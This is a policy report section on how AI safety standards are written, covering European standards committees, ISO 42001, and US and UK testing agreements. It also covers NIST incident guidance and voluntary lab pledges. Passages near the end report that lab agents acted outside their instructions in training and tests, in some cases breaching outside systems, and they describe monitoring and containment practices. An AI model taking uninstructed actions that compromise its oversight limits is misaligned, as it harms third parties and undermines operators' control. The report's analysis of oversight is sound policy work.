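CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members, including Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A company that wants a seat joins the standards body of a country where it has a branch, pays a membership fee and asks to be on the national delegation.

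Five working groups write the drafts. Their experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. The stages resemble ISO's, but the national members vote twice, first during a public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national member, and again in a formal vote on the revised text. If the standard passes, the members must adopt it as a national standard.

ISO and the European bodies use the same definition of consensus, which requires that no important interest remains opposed on a substantial point. A determined minority can therefore delay a draft for a long time, and someone has to judge which interests count as important.

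In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot write the text or vote. The Commission's power lies mainly before and after the drafting, when it issues the request for a standard and decides whether to cite the finished version in the EU's Official Journal. Until the standard is cited, a company that follows it is not presumed to have met its legal duty.

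This reverses the roles in the code of practice, where the AI Office picked the writers and companies commented. The drafting is still joint, because the Commission can get a text changed by making clear that it would otherwise refuse to cite it.

### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The request covered ten topics, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then a second one in August.

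That September, the two bodies' technical boards froze new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the request. In October they told the committee to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passes its enquiry to skip the formal vote. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, reports that some experts in the working groups had concerns about these decisions and that the committee's chair drew up a plan to address those concerns.

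Skipping the vote saves time but sacrifices some quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the standard's next version. Companies could therefore gain legal protection by following a standard even after a commenter had pointed out a real flaw in it.

EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI, including documentation and controls over an AI system's whole life cycle. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, shows a formal approval vote closing on 11 June, so this standard apparently did not take the shortcut of skipping that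 vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and a Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The other main standards are further behind. The list below draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

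| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026, publication listed for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency, human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
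| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias, quality of datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

The boards had wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, but the listed dates for cybersecurity and logging are later than that. EN 18286 took legal effect three months after it was adopted. If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, companies could rely on it from about September 2027.

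### The law waits for the standards

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days before the first of these dates, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the late standards as a reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

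When she presented the proposal, Virkkunen said the Commission was not backing down and only wanted the standards in place before the rules applied. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports her remarks and mentions media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied to ease the rules.

Companies that would have had to pay for compliance benefit from delay, and some of them have employees on the committee. No evidence has emerged that anyone stalled on purpose, but companies have little reason to hurry when a late standard can postpone their duty to comply. The code of practice was also late, by two months, but the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models still began on schedule.

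Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications", technical rules of its own that give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows this when, among other things, the standards bodies miss their deadline. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines by February 2026, when the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to use this power at that stage. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

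The Commission has decent reasons for this restraint. A text that industry and civil society have argued over for years probably contains fewer impractical demands than one officials write in a hurry, and the Commission would have to find people to write it. But the fallback puts little pressure on the committee if the Commission declines to use it even after two missed deadlines.

### Who is in the room

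CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own from people who said online, often on LinkedIn, that they took part. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Among the firms that build frontier models or invest heavily in them, the group found four current Microsoft employees, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It also found four from IBM.

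The Commission has cited a different figure, from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be closer than they look, because an independent consultant could be classed as industry or as independent, and the campaigners' sample covers less than half of a committee of over 300. Outsiders can't resolve the difference because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform. In January 2025, before the questionnaire went out, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

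Microsoft, Amazon and Google account for only about 5% of the people the campaigners found, so the charge that large firms dominate has to rest on more than their share of seats. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager. A multinational can join several national delegations, and consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and give everyone else their starting point.

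These accounts come from participants who were unhappy with the process, and some are anonymous. They are plausible partly because the rules make such tactics easy. Trade unions, by contrast, are short of experts. ETUC (2026) told a meeting of committee officers that it does not have 34 experts, one for each voting national member. It called its formal right to give an opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The EU pays ETUC about €366,000 a year towards its standards work across all industries.

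In reply, the Commission says that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the standards' main users. It rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. This is a good argument for consulting such people but a weaker one for letting them write the text, since the code's drafters got industry's knowledge through workshops and written comments. However, the code those independent drafters produced was not especially strict.

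Naming committee members' employers would address part of the complaint, and the committees would lose no expertise. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but it took no position on minutes or participant lists. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In April 2026 she wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important issues about transparency remained. She had announced no outcome by October.

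### Was it slow because it was inclusive?

Wide participation slowed the work. When two of the drafts went to internal ballots in June 2025, members sent in a substantial number of comments, and the working group had to hold meetings to resolve them. The boards' remedy is further evidence of this, since a small group of experts who are already active has fewer people to satisfy. The remedy also favours those who could afford to become active.

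But the committee had other handicaps. The Commission sent its request more than a year before the AI Act was published, so the experts began drafting for a law whose wording could still change. They also had to write the first harmonised standards for fundamental rights, whereas earlier ones dealt with matters such as whether a toy is flammable. How much bias a hiring system may show is a political question that engineers cannot settle by measuring more accurately.

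The history of EN 18286 also suggests that inclusiveness is not the only cause of the delays. It was the first of the requested standards to be finished, even though a body representing small businesses chairs the working group that wrote it and the consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed from the beginning. Its subject probably helped, because people who disagree about how much bias is acceptable can still agree that a company should document its decisions.

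Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee until recently, has acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on process and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Inclusive drafting may therefore weaken a standard as well as slow it down, if members agree most easily on the parts that constrain them least. It is too early to know whether companies will follow these standards more faithfully because they helped write them, since the duties do not apply until December 2027. For most high-risk systems, the company will do the conformity assessment itself.

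### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the most relevant formal standard that frontier companies already visibly follow. It dates from 2023 and comes from SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission. To earn a certificate, an organisation must show an auditor that it has a working management system for AI, with a policy, people responsible for it, a procedure for assessing risks, and regular reviews that lead to corrections. Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate for several AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

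An ISO 42001 audit checks whether a lab has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it. It does not measure what a model can do, so the auditor need not find out whether the lab's latest model can break into a bank's computer systems. Certificates for ISO management systems normally last three years, with a lighter audit each year, and a lab may release several generations of model in that time.

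The Commission considered whether ISO 42001 could serve in place of EN 18286 and decided that it could not, because ISO 42001 and the AI Act use fundamentally different concepts of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the organisation's own goals, while the AI Act addresses harm to people. A lab could therefore manage risks to its own goals very well and still neglect harm to people.

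EN 18286 is closer to the law, but it is also a standard for organisations. Neither document limits what a model may be able to do. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. SC 42 has a project on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A common test method would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

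OpenAI reports in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it now takes part in SC 42, so the early complaint that leading labs stayed away from these committees is at least partly out of date.

### The Appia Foundation's plan

OpenAI also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to make formal standards easier to check. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 17 June 2026. Other founding members include Google, Microsoft, Mastercard, Ericsson, Siemens and the AI insurer Armilla, according to *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026).

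Appia plans to turn international standards into criteria that an outside assessor can apply. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI* describes two layers of specifications, one with requirements and guidance and the other with the material needed for an assessment. They would apply to separate parts of the supply chain, so a company building on another firm's model could reuse the evidence from that firm's assessment. The specifications would be public.

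The founders' statements from the summer of 2026 describe planned work and include no finished criteria. If Appia succeeds, an assessor could test a claim which ISO 42001 leaves to the company's own procedures. But the founders whom Armilla names are all companies, and several sell the systems that assessors would examine. They would be writing the part of the standard that matters most, the criteria for passing, outside the committees where trade unions and consumer groups at least have a seat.

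## Testing agreements and guidance at the American and British institutes

A lab can sign an agreement with a government institute and hand over its model for testing before release, without waiting for a standards committee. Five developers have such agreements with the American institute at NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has arrangements with major labs. The agreements do not set a standard for how safe a model must be, but they give both sides practice in measuring what models can do, and a standard would depend on such measurements. The American institute has also written guidance for labs, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone follows it.

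### From a list to a signed agreement

The British government began with *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which its technology department published in October 2023, days before the government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The paper described nine kinds of safety practice, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The government wrote the text alone and asked leading labs to publish their own policies under the same headings, which several did before the summit. But the paper set no minimum requirements, so a lab could write something under every heading without committing to anything an outsider could check.

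Britain and the United States both announced their institutes at the time of the summit. In August 2024 the American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with the British institute to give the companies feedback on safety. By the end of that year the two institutes had jointly tested models before release. NIST still lists one of these tests in its news archive.

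Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," his department said in a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. But testing continued, and on 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the two sides had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The announcement does not give the terms, so outsiders cannot tell what either side conceded.

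These agreements are more fully joint than the EU's code of practice, because a lab can refuse to sign until it is satisfied with the terms. The labs' strong position probably helps explain why the agreements exist, and it also limits what the government can ask for.

### What each side brings to a test

The lab supplies a model that the public cannot yet use. According to NIST, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If an ordinary version refuses a dangerous request, the tester learns that the refusal worked, but not whether the model could have done the task. Testers can measure that ability with a version that has no safeguards, then use the ordinary version to see how well its safeguards hold up against someone trying to get round them.

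The government supplies people and information that a lab would struggle to hire or buy. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies, who give feedback and may take part in the tests. An expert who knows what is difficult about running a real weapons programme can judge whether a model's answer would help one. Some of that knowledge is secret, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

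Some tests have led companies to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of findings by the American and British institutes. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to publicise a success. They are still better evidence than a general claim to follow good practice, because each describes a specific fault that an outsider found and the change that followed.

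By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a lot for a voluntary scheme, and some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. But the agreements also cover assessment after release, and the announcement doesn't include figures for how many tests took place early enough to affect a launch or how often a lab ignored the findings.

UK AISI also routinely tests models before release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it had done so with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports. He credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with the labs. A second institute can catch what the first missed, and its results are harder for any single government to play down.

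A lab benefits immediately from a test by the American or British institute because it learns about flaws in private and can fix them before customers or attackers find them. OpenAI also benefited immediately when it adopted Anthropic's connection format. Such benefits can keep labs cooperating without the threat of a fine, as long as testing is convenient. If an evaluation threatened to delay a launch by two months while a rival went ahead, the lab would again face a prisoner's dilemma, and neither institute could make it wait.

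### How a test method becomes a standard

Small choices in how a test is run can change its result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will probably report a failure. A tester who allows ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. A reader comparing their reports could think they had tested two different models, one safer than the other.

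Evaluators therefore need to agree on such details before they can compare labs. NIST has published several documents on the subject. In AI 800-3, it argues that evaluators would get more valid results if they stated which statistical model they used in their analysis. CAISI has also drafted best practices for automated benchmark tests and opened them to public comment.

In December 2025 CAISI hosted members of an international network of government institutes in San Diego, along with representatives of industry and other technical organisations, to look for points of agreement on automated tests. The network published the resulting practices and the unsettled questions in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that CAISI drew on its own work with industry and that the preliminary consensus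 reflects many of CAISI's existing efforts.

NIST has another way to get a method into a formal standard. In 2023 it set up a consortium of more than 280 organisations to work on guidelines and measurement. One of its task groups writes what NIST calls "zero drafts", preliminary standards on testing that are as complete as the group can make them. NIST then submits them to the private standards bodies. This gives a committee a text to start from, whereas in Europe committees start without one, which gives an advantage to whichever company brings its internal policy.

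Government purchasing could spread the same methods. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement.

A method can become the norm before a standards committee has approved it. A lab that expects the institute to run a certain test has a good reason to run it first. Once several labs do so, their engineers will know the method and the committee will be reluctant to choose another. The public record covers the institutes' part in this process much better than the labs', so it is uncertain how far the labs' own tests have converged.

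Even full convergence would not settle which test results are acceptable. The announced agreements do not specify any result that would require a lab to hold back a model.

### AI 800-1, a draft without a final version

NIST's AI 800-1 recommends how labs should address misuse of "dual-use" models, general-purpose systems that people could also use to cause serious harm. Its practices are voluntary. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for guidance of this kind. Staff at the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote the text.

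Anyone could comment on the draft guidelines on managing misuse risk in two rounds, the first from 8 August to 9 September 2024 and the second from 15 January to 15 March 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*). According to the Federal Register notice, the institute revised the text in response to the first round and added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyber misuse. Feedback from more than 70 experts went into the second draft, according to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*.

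Some commenters thought their feedback had influenced the guidance. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also notes several changes in line with the group's earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines. The two groups wanted rather different things from AI policy, so either the institute accepted suggestions from a wide range of groups or the changes they noticed were not the contentious ones.

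The SIIA, a trade association for software companies, argued in response to the first draft that the institute should recommend practices only where it could also offer technical guidance, and label the rest "aspirational". The association had a commercial interest in lighter expectations, but it was right that a company cannot follow an instruction to measure a risk if nobody knows how to measure it. The institutes' testing work could eventually develop those methods.

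AI 800-1 is a unilateral text in the sense used here, because companies and campaigners could submit arguments but the institute decided what to do with them. The guidance also depended on White House support, which it lost when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, five days after the comment period on the second draft had opened.

Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of comments in March 2025 and lists no final version. A March 2026 update to Werner's article still calls the guidance a draft and describes the project as active as of August 2025. There is no clear evidence that any lab follows the guidance, but this is only weak evidence against government-written standards in general, because labs never had a finished text to accept or reject.

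### Ten practices for incidents in training and testing

In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that their agents had acted outside their instructions during training or tests. On 16 October, NIST published guidance on such incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices.

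NIST's institute had by then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reports that an executive order had directed agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The practices therefore refer to SI agents, but they cover the same systems as other AI guidance.

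The agencies grouped the practices into five stages, which the National Law Review summarises:

| Stage | Subjects of the practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; stopping undesired activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
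| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

Some of this guidance is precise enough to check. An auditor can find out whether a lab keeps time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with. The advice on recovery includes something like a performance test, in which the lab replays the incident to see whether its strengthened controls would have caught it. Other parts rely on the lab's judgement. The agencies advise a lab to start or resume a training run only when its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, and different leadership teams could accept very different levels.

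The most influential part may turn out to be the agencies' definition of an "SI control incident". Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, an SI control incident originates in the AI system. One or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromise the limits that the operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. If an outsider tricks an agent into doing damage, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions do not count. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

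The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews what companies and others told NIST when it sought views on agent security. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that the federal definitions of an incident did not fit cases in which an agent with permission to act causes harm. Seven months later the government had a definition for those cases. NIST may have reached the same conclusion independently, but this is the best public sign that companies influenced the content.

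The labs could also work with NIST on incident response. Under the AI Action Plan, NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on this, as Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, reminded participants at a NIST workshop that May. Cihon, who had once warned that standards have trouble influencing the leading developers, was now at CAISI. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One set of slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), covered how the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs, shares information.

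### Feedback from Task Group 8

Task Group 8 of NIST's consortium, which deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, also gave the agencies feedback on the text. MeriTalk describes it as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so frontier labs were presumably among its members. The group was very new, and is not among the six task groups listed in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, last updated on 30 July. If NIST set it up after that date, its members had at most eleven weeks to meet and comment before the practices came out.

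Outsiders will struggle to learn what they changed. To join the consortium, an organisation must sign a research agreement with NIST, and the version NIST sent to members in 2026 restricts their public remarks about the consortium to a fixed statement. NIST also asks members to submit opinion articles for clearance before publishing them. Such rules may help competitors talk frankly about their own failures, but they also mean that the public cannot compare a lab's comments with the final wording, as it could with the published comments on AI 800-1.

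NIST also renamed the consortium in May 2026, dropping "Safety Institute" from its title, and gave it a wider remit that includes promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop, which covers government technology, described this as part of a trend away from safety. That description is only partly fair, because NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security at the same time.

The October practices were a little more joint than AI 800-1, because a group with direct experience of such agents could comment before publication. But the three agencies controlled the wording, and no company could veto it. The practices are therefore also a government standard written after consultation, by the definition used here.

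In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote mainly for labs and neglected the outsiders whose systems agents enter. The executive counts about 30 cases that four labs disclosed between July and October, around half of which reached an outside party. The practices do advise labs to notify third parties whose systems an agent compromised, but they offer those parties little help in protecting themselves, a service that security companies like Mitiga sell.

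The advice could also make the most visible difference in notification. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government website 84 days after it happened, according to the same article. In the October text, the agencies recommend sharing details with the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* contrasts this with a Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident, a deadline an inspector could enforce by checking dates.

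There is no clear evidence yet that any lab has changed its procedures because of the practices, which were less than two months old in early December 2026. The practices may gain force through the courts even if no agency enforces them. The National Law Review's contributor, who also serves on a consortium task force, expects them to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. Trout and colleagues similarly predict that American courts will favour free NIST guidance over standards that cost money.

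### Access that depends on governments

Neither institute can order a lab to submit a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers when describing the center's role. The commerce secretary and a White House plan gave CAISSI its testing role, and a later secretary could reverse that without asking Congress. CAISSI's first director left in February 2025, and Chris Fall was in charge by the time of the May 2026 agreements.

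Priorities have changed along with the names. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas, which included the spread of AI through the American economy and competition with China. Of the five, secure deployment was the closest to safety. The centre still tests for serious cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but its mandate is now to focus on "demonstrable risks", so it will give less help to labs planning for risks that nobody has yet demonstrated.

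A government can easily interrupt the British side of the work, as events in September 2026 showed. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only American organisations had access. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

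The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the unnamed American official explained to Mint's source that these were American companies. Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable concern about models that can break into computers. Kelly (2026) still counted the episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

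As reported, the request puts American testing before British testing but does not ban British access, so its effect depends on timing. If American testers need four weeks and the lab releases the model in the fifth, UK AISI has at most a week to find a fault that the lab could still fix before launch. If the lab releases the model as soon as the Americans finish, UK AISI can test it only after the public has it.

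Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on 12 October that his government had spent weeks working with Washington and the labs to retain access to models before their release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports his announcement that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That was the only model he named, and the reported request had not mentioned Google. His speech shows that British testing continued, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing their newest models on the old terms.

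This case fits poorly with the idea that joint work secures compliance. The labs had cooperated with UK AISI for years, and OpenAI had submitted its flagship model shortly before the interruption. The reported cause was a request from a third party with more power over the labs than the British government has. A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to refuse the request, though it might also have left them with contradictory demands from two governments.

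### Can institutes write international standards?

Before these changes, Fort (2024) argued in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that institutes should have a larger role for three reasons. They have technical experts inside government who can contribute research and speak with public authority. They already work with one another across borders. And they can bring together companies, academics and others in their own countries, so that a national position reflects more than the views of those who can afford to attend committee meetings.

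Fort compares three groups of countries that institutes could join. She rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work as legitimate, and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
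| United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Members of ISO's AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The Seoul group consists of ten countries and the EU, which declared support for international standards at a summit where labs also made safety commitments. These governments were fairly like-minded, so they could move fast, and Fort hoped that others would copy their work. But outsiders, especially China, might reject rules written by a small group of mostly rich countries. Most of the institutes would also need a new mandate and more staff, including UK AISI, which had no formal role in writing standards.

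Talks between the United States and China would cover many of the leading developers, and a common plan for handling incidents could build some trust. The talks would probably be private and exclude most other countries, industry and civil society. Fort considered the main obstacle to be American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies.

At ISO, each country has only one member body, so an institute could take part only as an adviser or by getting one of its experts nominated to a working group. ISO's procedure is slow, and its members are general standards organisations that depend on others for expertise in AI. Fort saw a risk that industry would fill this gap in expertise, and thought institutes could reduce that risk by advising national delegations. She also pointed out that institutes, unlike standards bodies, do not depend on selling their texts and could make standards more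 widely available.

The three groups could work in parallel. The Seoul countries might draft a standard quickly and then submit it to ISO for wider approval, much as NIST does with its zero drafts.

The network that published the testing practices in February 2026 most closely resembles Fort's first group. NIST lists ten members, Kenya and nine from the Seoul group. Germany and Italy signed the declaration but are not on NIST's list, though the EU is. So far the network has agreed on some ways of running automated tests. The safety thresholds that Fort thought like-minded governments could set are harder to agree on, because governments must say how much risk is acceptable.

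Governments' aims have also diverged since she wrote. CAISSI's mandate includes working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. Those instructions give other countries less reason to regard the institute as a neutral author of standards, though it can still do excellent science. In September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles and standards. Business Standard reports that Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

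Fort thought incident response was the most suitable subject for negotiations between the United States and China. In October, the American agencies published their own incident response practices. The NSA helped write them, which is unlikely to encourage Beijing to adopt them. CAISI has meanwhile assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, but its mandate describes such work as the evaluation of "adversary" systems, which is very different from the negotiations Fort had in mind.

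## Pledges negotiated between governments and labs

Testing agreements cover one lab at a time, and most of their terms are confidential. Governments have also negotiated pledges with many labs at once and published the text. The main ones are the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and two texts from the autumn of 2026, a White House accord and the Paris call. All are voluntary and none carries a penalty, so they are a fairly direct test of whether companies keep promises they aren't forced to keep.

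| Text | Companies that signed | Main promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Test models, protect their weights, report on risks | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at launch | Publish a safety framework and follow it | February 2025 for the framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | None reported |
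| Paris call, November 2026 | 9 or 10 | Independent evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | None |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four. Google and Meta signed the first three, and Microsoft signed every text except the accord.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House published the three-page text, but it is unclear how much of the wording came from the companies.

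The signatories promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect model weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

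The July 2023 version of the White House's voluntary commitments covered only models more powerful than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind the leaders could have signed it and never built a model it covered. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the commitments stayed in place, at least formally.

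### Scoring sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), published two years after the first signatures, is the most thorough check of compliance. The commitments do not specify how much testing or security is enough, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model.

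They then looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

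| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is partly an artefact of the scoring, because companies that don't generate audio or images usually got the points anyway. The eight companies that do averaged 84%, which would still be the highest score. Excluding the four indicators for this commitment lowers the overall average from 53% to about 47%.

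Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the security of model weights because they score Palantir inconsistently. In the text, Palantir scores 0% and the average is 17%, while in the tables it scores 100% and the average is 23%. Security is the weakest area in both cases, and the difference changes the overall average by less than a percentage point.

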